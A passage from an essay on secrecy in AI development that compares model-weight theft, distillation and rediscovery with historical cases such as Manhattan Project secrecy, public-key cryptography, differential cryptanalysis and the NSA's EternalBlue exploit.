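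The case shows that one employee could copy a large amount of confidential material, but not that China gained anything from it. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone. The US government nonetheless imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

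Court cases are a poor guide to how much theft takes place, because prosecutors can charge only the thieves they catch, and a competent intelligence service tries to avoid detection. A clumsy thief got past Google's controls for months, which suggests that a skilled one could too.

A model's weights can also be easier to protect from theft than the ideas used to train it. The weights of a large model fill a file so big that a company can watch for anyone moving it and limit how fast data leaves its network. The idea behind a better training method may fit on one page, or an engineer may remember it and take it to a new job.

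Stolen knowledge saves time but does not replace the work. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. An AI company with stolen methods would still need chips, data and engineers who understand the methods. But a year is a long time in AI, and a thief who also gets the model's weights can skip the training.

### Copying and rediscovery

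A rival can also copy an AI model by distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. The rival needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips to train it, so distillation helps a strong competitor more than a beginner.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing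 models.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, an American company could slow its rivals by keeping its best models to itself, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. But if Chinese developers would have made most of the progress anyway, the company would be withholding its models from the public without slowing its rivals much.

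Secrets last even less time when rivals can discover the same ideas independently. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid most of its reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and described its training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, so the similarity may have had more than one cause.

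Learning that a problem can be solved often helps rivals a great deal. Haotian Ding notes that OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that others had made a breakthrough. About 10,000 of its AI agents found a solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a colleague at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If OpenAI is right, a rumour alone was enough to make it try.

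AI makes this kind of rediscovery faster. A human team that heard such a rumour might have needed years to find the answer. A company that can set thousands of AI agents to work only needs to know which problem to give them and that solving it is worth the cost of the chips.

Published weights limit how long many capabilities stay exclusive. The best models with published weights are Chinese and trail the leading American products by some months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later it led the open models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

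Open models lag further behind unreleased models than behind products on sale. If open models are six months behind the best products, and a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, then the public can freely download today what the company's staff had a year ago. A year is a short time to keep a trade secret, but long enough to fight an election or a war with a tool that nobody else has. The lag could grow if companies stopped selling their best models or Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs.

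### Whether rivals learn before the public

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would hide AGI development from the American public but not from the Chinese government. He once thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out about a secret project by spying and hacking. His main evidence is the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

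His reasoning is sound. A foreign intelligence service needs only one good source, and it keeps what it learns to itself. Citizens learn a secret only if someone publishes it, and an employee who does that risks losing their career or going to prison. For example, the public did not learn of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI's internal forum until July 2024.

But one famous case doesn't establish a rule. American intelligence knew the Soviet Union was building missiles, yet got the number wrong by a factor of dozens or more. When South Africa refused to let inspectors into its reactors, the United States suspected it was hiding something. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that foreign governments still failed to realise how far the country had got, and by 1990 it had built six nuclear weapons. In the case of Linwei Ding, information leaked, but no recipient has been confirmed.

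These examples suggest that a rival will probably learn that a large project exists but may misjudge how well it is going. This supports Kokotajlo's argument in part, because if China already knows that an American company has automated its research, hiding the fact from Americans protects little. But publishing the exact capabilities could still tell China something new. OpenAI also changed its plans as soon as it heard the Navier–Stokes rumour about what others might have achieved, which counts against the idea that rivals are already doing everything they can.

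Kokotajlo proposes telling the public what the newest systems can do and why their developers think them safe, and letting outside scientists study them. He would keep the weights secret so that terrorists can't get them. He accepts that hostile governments would learn some things sooner, but he thinks ten to a thousand times as much brainpower would go into finding flaws in the safety case.

### When states reveal a capability and when they hide it

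Governments sometimes want rivals to know what they can do. The United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in 1952 and 1953, and Emery-Xu and colleagues see these tests as demonstrations meant to deter. A weapon can deter rivals only if they know about it, but that knowledge may also help them find a defence.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2020) argue that a state loses little by revealing a weapon if the enemy would need many years to counter it, or if another weapon could do the same job. They think a state has more reason to hide a unique capability that the enemy could quickly make useless.

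Late in the Cold War, the United States revealed some military plans and hid others. In 1986 its navy published a strategy that included hunting Soviet missile submarines. Moscow could not quickly make its submarines quiet enough to be safe, so the navy could put pressure on it without losing much of its advantage. The United States kept secret Canopy Wing, a programme for disrupting the Soviet high command's communications. The Soviet Union might have been able to fix the weaknesses the programme relied on if it had known about them. East German intelligence learned of the programme anyway from an American soldier who sold secrets.

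By the same reasoning, states should hide most AI tools for breaking into computers, because a single software update can make such a tool useless. A government has less to lose by revealing that its AI designs better drones or plans supplies faster, since the enemy can't remove that advantage by fixing a flaw. It may still stay quiet to avoid encouraging imitation.

A state can also try to reveal that it has a capability while hiding the details. For example, it could say that its AI can disable power stations without saying which ones or how. But it would have difficulty being believed, because an empty threat about AI is as easy to make as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were. A convincing demonstration usually gives away something useful, such as a flaw that the state can then no longer exploit.

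This choice also affects citizens. A government that wants to deter an enemy has a reason to announce what it can do, and the announcement reaches its own voters. If it plans to use a capability in secret, it tells neither the enemy nor the voters. The public is therefore least likely to hear about AI systems that work only while nobody expects them, including systems that could be used against the public.

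### Why inspection can expose what it checks

An agreement to slow or limit AI would need a way to check that everyone keeps it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why states often refuse such checks even when both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons. An inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see enough to plan an attack. A deal is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to reveal violations and low enough to keep both sides secure.

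That level exists for some weapons. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. This was enough to check the limits they had agreed on, and neither side could learn from it how to defeat the other's missiles. After the 1991 Gulf War, by contrast, United Nations inspectors needed access to Iraqi military and government sites to look for banned weapons. American intelligence used the inspections to listen in on the forces that protected Saddam Hussein, so Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where it had no weapons to hide.

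AI is closer to the Iraqi case. Analysts can use satellite images to spot a large data centre and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they can't tell whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. To be sure, an inspector might ask for the training code, the data or a record of what each chip did. The code would reveal methods worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a map of the computer network would help anyone trying to steal the weights or sabotage the site.

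Companies in the same country face a milder version of this problem. Anthropic showed METR evidence that it then redacted from the public report, so competitors and the public had to rely on METR's word. Rival governments would find this arrangement harder to accept, because they would have to agree on an inspector that neither side suspects of working for the other.

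## What nuclear secrecy did at home and abroad

Both sides of the argument about secret AI appeal to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The project took Japan by surprise, but Soviet spies infiltrated it while most of Congress knew nothing about it. After the war, American officials kept much of the secrecy and used part of it to hide embarrassing facts from the public.

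### The physicists' silence

Scientists started keeping secrets about the bomb before any government asked them to. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and lived in New York, realized that if each split atom released more neutrons, these could split further atoms in a chain reaction. He feared a German bomb and asked his colleagues to stop publishing. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to go along with the majority.

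Szilard's group proposed that authors send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts. American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and could lose funding if someone else published first. A news report had also wrongly suggested that Americans had already published his team's result.

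In June 1940, as France fell, American physicists accepted censorship. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission, and his committee decided which to hold back. The government took no part. Breit promised to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would keep the credit.

| Finding | Published at the time? | What followed |
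|---|---|---|
| A splitting uranium atom releases several neutrons (April 1939) | Yes, by Joliot's team | Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons (spring 1940) | No | German scientists got this wrong and gave up on carbon |
| A reactor should produce a new element, later called plutonium, that can undergo fission (May 1940) | No | Germany and others missed a clue to the easiest route to a bomb |
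| Uranium struck by neutrons produces neptunium, a step towards plutonium (June 1940) | Yes, by physicists at Berkeley | Other physicists protested, which helped Breit impose censorship |

The carbon result is the best evidence that the silence worked. The kind of reactor physicists had in mind needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and pure carbon does this cheaply. German scientists used heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the silence also misled British and Soviet scientists, who thought carbon unpromising too.

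### Flerov's letter to Stalin

American scientists' silence also helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb, according to Igor Golovin, a Soviet participant quoted on JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. They reported this in an American journal, and no American responded.

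Flerov then noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one. The New York Review of Books, in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, says it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

Soviet spies learned of British and American work on an atomic bomb soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*. The Wilson Center, a research institute, credits both the spies and Soviet scientists with prompting Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. He made it a top priority only in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked.

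Flerov could interpret the gap in the journals because he knew what should have been there. Very few American citizens could have done the same, so a foreign expert learned more from the gap than they did.

### Fear of a German bomb

American and British scientists worked as fast as they did largely because they feared that Germany was ahead. Germany had a military uranium project from September 1939. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, says that by April 1940 American officials had heard that a large part of a leading research institute in Berlin was working on uranium.

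In 1942 the German army concluded that it could not have a bomb in time to affect the war, and the German programme stayed small. The Allies found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944, when an American intelligence team captured documents in Strasbourg. By then they had spent more than two years racing to build a bomb before a country that had largely given up trying. Secrecy did Germany little good here, because it hid a weakness that might have reassured the Allies.

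The news did not stop the American project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in December 1944 because his reason for joining was gone, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, which had no serious prospect of building its own.

### Compartments and Congress

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, allowed people to know only what their jobs required. At the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, the colour of a badge showed what its wearer could learn. Inference (2021) describes yellow badges for guards, who could hear no classified information, and white badges for scientists, who could learn the technical secrets they needed. Restricting information too much would have slowed the work, so the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium for everyone with a white badge.

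*To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, reports that about half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project. Most did not know what they were helping to build, so they could not object. In the autumn of 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt had limited discussion of general policy to six people: himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff and two science administrators.

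Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion, without debating it. Roebke thinks avoiding a debate was almost certainly one reason for the secrecy, since legislators would never have voted so much money for an untested weapon. In 1944 officials told a few congressional leaders enough to get the money approved. Harry Truman had come across the project as a senator investigating war spending, and the secretary of war had asked him to leave it alone. Roebke says Truman had no real knowledge of the bomb until 12 days after he became president.

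Some of this continued after the war, even though Congress had set up a committee to oversee nuclear weapons. Its members had security clearances and a legal right to information about the stockpile. In 1951 they were still trying to find out how many weapons the country had, what kinds they were and where they were kept, because the secretary of defense had refused to tell them.

### What Soviet spies obtained

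Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Even with the design, Soviet scientists still had to do most of the work. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that they used Fuchs's data to coordinate their research, check their results and set a goal. Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) note in *Roundtable Review 15-11* that they also had to measure the properties of their own materials, because Soviet solder and epoxy differed from American ones.

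The United States also published a good deal itself. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves released Smyth's account of the project, which Soviet scientists read. It explained the physics and how much effort it took to produce plutonium, but left out implosion, the method of squeezing the plutonium until it explodes. Groves wanted the public to see how the project had spent its money. The account also made clear to scientists what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret.

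### Secrecy by subject

In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a new legal category called Restricted Data. This category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing material for them, and using that material to generate power, except data that the AEC had decided was safe to publish.

Restricted Data is secret because of its subject alone, whoever produces it, whereas ordinary classification requires an official's decision. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist with no government job who works out a better bomb design at home may not publish it.

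Congress might have followed Oppenheimer, who wanted to control nuclear materials more than knowledge. But while a congressional committee was working on the law in early 1946, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, thinks Restricted Data might never have existed without that leak.

The category also covered information produced by private companies. In 1969 the physicist Keith Brueckner, working with a private company, applied for patents on a way to produce fusion power with lasers. Officials told him his ideas were classified because weapons scientists had already had similar ones in secret, which he could not have known. The two sides eventually compromised. The government last classified privately produced nuclear information in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), which calls the policy constitutionally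 questionable.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had little training in physics and no security clearance. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who helped invent the bomb. Morland thought secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and he wanted to show that they could understand the subject.

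The government sued to stop the article, and in March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred its publication. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would violate its freedom of speech, but that wrongly allowing the article might lead to nuclear war. The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by an amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so an appeals court never decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

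Warren upheld the law, but the secret did not last. By suing, the government revealed to the world that Morland's drawings were worth suppressing. Morland also discovered that the government had declassified the same secret by mistake. The idea was already 28 years old, and the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. Warren's fear was still reasonable, since he had to decide before anyone could know that.

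### Secrecy turned on the public

In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton had set up to examine decades of government research, reported that officials had kept some secrets mainly to protect themselves. In the clearest case, Manhattan Project researchers injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients between 1945 and 1947 to learn how the body handles it, so that they could protect workers in weapons plants. ACHRE concluded that nobody expected the injections to benefit the patients, and that the patients probably did not know this or consent to it.

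In December 1946 a senior medical officer recommended releasing a paper on two of the patients who received these injections, because it revealed nothing that the security rules protected. The AEC took over the project the next month and refused to release it. An official warned that the paper might lead to a "devastating lawsuit", according to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*. On 17 April 1947 a memorandum by Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made it general policy to withhold papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to classify them as secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes the memorandum.

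That year the AEC also adopted better rules for future research, including written informed consent and a reasonable hope that the patient would benefit. These rules made the old experiments harder to disclose, because the AEC would declassify only experiments that met them, and the plutonium injections did not. The AEC also told few researchers about the rules, so the public could not use them to judge the agency.

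The AEC's insurance branch then began reviewing research papers before release. In 1948 it worried that one paper might arouse "claim consciousness" among former employees. The AEC said publicly that only national security justified secrecy. It kept a full report on the plutonium experiments from the public until 1971, although safety procedures across the industry relied on the data. In 1973 officials studied two surviving patients from the experiments again without telling them why.

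Secrecy also covered fallout, the radioactive material that nuclear explosions spread. Researchers collected animal milk and human urine downwind of bomb tests and called the work "nutritional studies". They used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn infants. In December 1949, in an experiment known as the Green Run, the government released radioactive gas from its plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, to practise detecting distant nuclear plants. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the radioactivity released at almost 28,000 curies. Nobody warned the people living nearby, and the public learned of the experiment only from documents released in 1986.

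ACHRE also found much in the officials' favour. The plutonium research still helps protect nuclear workers, and the committee could not establish that the injections had physically harmed anyone. From about 1950, the government rarely classified the existence of human radiation experiments. But the committee judged that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and later dishonesty, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

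Some officials may have sincerely believed that public opposition threatened national security, because an outcry or a series of lawsuits could have slowed weapons production while the Soviet Union was building its own bomb. But the same reasoning would let officials hide anything voters might want to stop, including most of what voters need to know.

### Whether secrecy slowed the spread of the bomb

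Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. Secrecy may have helped keep the number down, but it is hard to say how much.

Wellerstein doubts that secrecy deserves much credit for slowing the spread of the bomb. He told D'Agostino that written information did not usually determine whether countries that sought the bomb succeeded or failed. Cost, treaties, allies, enemies and sabotage mattered more. He does find one argument for secrecy reasonable, which is that missing information can give diplomats more time by making a bomb slower or more expensive to build. There is little evidence for this, though the German mistake about carbon shows that one missing measurement can misdirect a programme.

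Knowledge in people's heads is also harder to keep secret than documents. The Soviet Union held the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe after the Second World War and put him to work on centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it. He had never seen one before, yet he developed a far more efficient design than the Americans had. After his release in 1956, he took his knowledge to the West. Iran's centrifuges are modified versions of his design.

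American secrecy also harmed policy. Wellerstein believes it helped the American stockpile grow so large, because even scholars assumed they knew too little to debate it. Much of the information was public, but people had come to regard the whole subject as forbidden.

### Bohr's case for openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr reluctantly supported Szilard's plan in 1939, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. By 1944 he was advising the Manhattan Project and thinking about what would follow the war. He expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb whatever the United States did. He argued that if the Soviets learned of the American project only when the bomb fell, they would assume hostile intentions and race to catch up.

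Bohr wanted Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell Stalin about the project before they used the bomb, without handing over the design, and to propose international control. Churchill was hostile, and in September 1944 the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians. In an open letter to the United Nations in 1950, Bohr called for an "open world" in which every country could see what the others were doing.

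Critics of international nuclear control argue that Stalin would have taken the shared information and refused inspections. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, two contributors to the roundtable on Wellerstein's book, raised international control as an alternative to American secrecy. In her introduction, Rindzevičiūtė answers that such control was very unlikely so early, because Soviet leaders distrusted the West and had their own secrets to protect. Soviet bomb designers were also loyal to the government and determined not to lose the arms race.

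The critics are probably right about control, but this doesn't show that telling Stalin about the project would have done much harm. His spies had already told him it existed, so Western leaders gained little secrecy by withholding the fact and gave up a chance to appear honest. It is impossible to test whether honesty would have changed his behaviour.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which most countries find harder to obtain than the knowledge of how a bomb works. Controlling the plants that make these materials can therefore limit the spread of bombs even after the secrets leak. Wellerstein gives the computer virus as a counterexample, because its code is the finished weapon. A model's weights are more like the virus. A thief needs only chips to run them, so guarding weights achieves more than guarding most nuclear secrets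 did.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, but manufacturers sell them in huge numbers for ordinary business use. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability also falls as methods improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink in the same way. Control of nuclear materials can last for decades, but control of chips causes a shorter delay unless governments keep tightening it.

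AI also differs from the Manhattan Project in who owns it. The American government owned the Manhattan Project and kept many of its records, which is why ACHRE could reconstruct so much 50 years later. Private companies build the leading American AI models, and citizens cannot request a company's files under the Freedom of Information Act. A company can also openly keep information confidential to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, whereas the AEC had to claim it was protecting security. But companies are usually easier to sue than the government, and employees who move between competing companies take knowledge with them.

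A law that made AI research secret from birth would be much harder to enforce than the Atomic Energy Act. Few people outside government had a reason to work on bombs in 1946, but researchers all over the world now work on AI and publish their results, and Chinese companies give away the weights of strong models. Brueckner came into conflict with the law because fusion has peaceful uses, and since nearly every improvement in AI also has them, an AI version of Restricted Data would constantly affect researchers like him.

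AI's many uses also change the danger at home. A government cannot use an atomic bomb to read its citizens' messages or replace striking workers, and nuclear secrecy harmed Americans mostly through the making and testing of weapons. An AI system built to analyse foreign communications can analyse domestic ones with little change. Openness about AI also has greater benefits. Wellerstein observes that releasing the size of a nozzle in a nuclear machine would do the public little good, but releasing a capable AI model could help doctors, teachers and small businesses.

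Finally, nuclear explosions are hard to hide. *Security Classification of Information*, an official history, counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, because it revealed that the bomb existed. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, and newspapers around the world soon reported the story. The United States never officially announced about a fifth of its tests, but even those left physical traces. By contrast, training an AI model produces no fallout, and its owner may be able to use it for years without the people affected finding out.

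### What still applies

If a company's researchers suddenly stop publishing on a promising subject, competitors who follow the field can guess why, as Flerov did. AI has far more researchers than nuclear physics had in 1940, so one group's silence is harder to notice, but rivals can also watch hiring and chip purchases. The experts best able to copy a secret project are likely to be the first to learn that it exists.

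The AEC's record is also a reason to ask officials and companies why they keep secrets, and to reject embarrassment and legal liability as grounds for hiding risks to other people. A written rule is not enough to prevent such secrecy. President Truman ordered in 1951 that officials use classification stamps only for national security, yet in the early 1970s officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections. Someone outside the organisation has to compare the hidden material with the stated reason.

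Secrets should also have an end date. In 1945 a committee led by the physicist Richard Tolman advised Groves that disclosure was in the nation's long-term interest, and by long-term it meant years, not decades. ACHRE found that officials often ignored the point at which information stopped being sensitive. AI secrets may lose their military value even faster, because rivals catch up within months or a few years. Records showing whom a government or company used an AI system on still matter to those people long after the system is obsolete.

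The plutonium case shows that officials can often keep a dangerous detail secret and still tell people what they need to know. ACHRE accepted that national security may have required hiding the names of the substances, but doctors could still have told patients that the injection was part of an experiment and would not help them. Likewise, a government that uses a secret AI model to decide who gets a visa can tell applicants that a machine assessed them, and on what grounds, without revealing anything that would help a rival build the model.

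## What secret ciphers, software flaws and biological weapons show

Unlike atomic bombs, codes and software need no rare materials. Someone who learns how to break a cipher or copies a hacking program can often use it on an ordinary computer the same day. That makes these cases closer precedents for many AI secrets than the Manhattan Project. The history of biological weapons also includes a government that hid an accident from the people who were dying from it.

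### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, wrote a secret paper showing that this was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for encrypting messages and keep a different one for decrypting them. But Ellis could not find a practical way to do it.

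In November 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a way to encrypt messages using numbers that the recipient makes public. It relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. In a toy version, the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Only someone who knows the two primes can work out that the second exponent is 7. Anyone can factor 33, but no published method lets an ordinary computer factor a product of two well-chosen primes with hundreds of digits each.

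GCHQ told its American counterpart, the NSA, but published nothing. American academics, who knew nothing of this work, soon had the same ideas.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | January 1970 (Ellis) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years 10 months |
| A practical method using prime numbers | November 1973 (Cocks) | August 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 9 months |
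| A way to reach a shared secret over an open line | January 1974 (Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier (IBM and the NSA) | 1990 (Biham and Shamir) | About 16 years |

GCHQ got little from its lead, because the methods needed more computing power than was practical at the time. The academics' version, known as RSA after its inventors' initials, later protected much of the internet. GCHQ revealed its part only in December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's paper and a few weeks after his death. The method had long been public by then, and keeping GCHQ's part secret mainly prevented three employees from getting credit.

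### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks used for decades. While working on it, its designers discovered a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key.

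The NSA already knew the technique and asked IBM to keep quiet about it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in a 1994 article on the strength of DES that the technique worked against many ciphers, and that publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. The designers strengthened DES against the technique without saying so.

Keeping the attack secret protected people who used DES but left users of other ciphers exposed. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, whose designers evidently did not know about the attack. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir broke FEAL after rediscovering it. Secrecy also made DES look suspicious. Critics had long feared that the NSA's changes to the design hid a back door, and the NSA could not reassure them without revealing the attack.

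The real weakness of DES, its short 56-bit keys, was public from the start. Critics warned in the 1970s that a rich attacker could try every possible key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

Differential cryptanalysis probably stayed secret so much longer than public-key cryptography because few outsiders were looking for it. Hardly any academics studied ciphers in 1974, but the spread of computer networks gave several of them a reason to work on sharing keys. An AI company should therefore expect a short lead on any problem its competitors are also working on, and perhaps a long one on a problem nobody else has thought of.

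### Secrecy orders on private inventors

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the American government stop people from publishing their own inventions. The patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency decides that publication would be harmful, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation, but they have to prove their losses.

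The act covers every field of technology, whereas Restricted Data covers only nuclear information. More than 5,000 orders were in force in September 2017, according to figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. Many cover government-funded work, but some apply to private inventors.

Two secrecy orders issued in April 1978 caused an outcry. One covered an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. His university protested, and the government lifted the order within about two months. The other covered a voice scrambler for ordinary radios that Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had invented with their own money. They went to the press, and the government lifted their order after about six months.

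These inventors could fight back because they knew about the orders and were willing to complain in public. An inventor who quietly obeys leaves no public trace, so the two famous cases are weak evidence of how often the government makes mistakes.

After these disputes, the NSA tried persuasion. In 1981 a panel of academics recommended that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers on cryptography before publishing them. Davida, who was on the panel, dissented. The act would not cover most AI research, because a company that keeps a training method as a trade secret does not apply for a patent on it.

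### Keeping software flaws for attack

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to the developer or keep it secret and use it for spying. Reporting it protects everyone who installs the fix, including the agency's targets. Keeping it secret may produce valuable intelligence, but it leaves everyone who uses the software exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

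The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw notifies the NSA, which runs the process. Other agencies then have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. A board from about ten departments and agencies weighs how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or police work. The board votes if its members can't agree, and every year it reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

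The board includes the Commerce and Treasury departments, which have reasons to care about businesses, but nobody from outside the government. Flaws that an agency obtains under certain confidentiality agreements may also be exempt. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, without saying how long it had used them first. An official report for 2023 gives the number of flaws disclosed, 39, but not the number the government kept.

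In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The process also doesn't bind companies. Anthropic voluntarily shared the flaws it found for Project Glasswing.

### From EternalBlue to WannaCry

EternalBlue was NSA software that exploited a flaw in the file-sharing part of Microsoft Windows. It let an attacker run code on another computer without its user clicking on anything. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Former employees described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary, and some said that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

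In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the group published one of the tools, EternalBlue. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, attackers launched WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. It encrypted people's files, and the attackers demanded payment to restore them.

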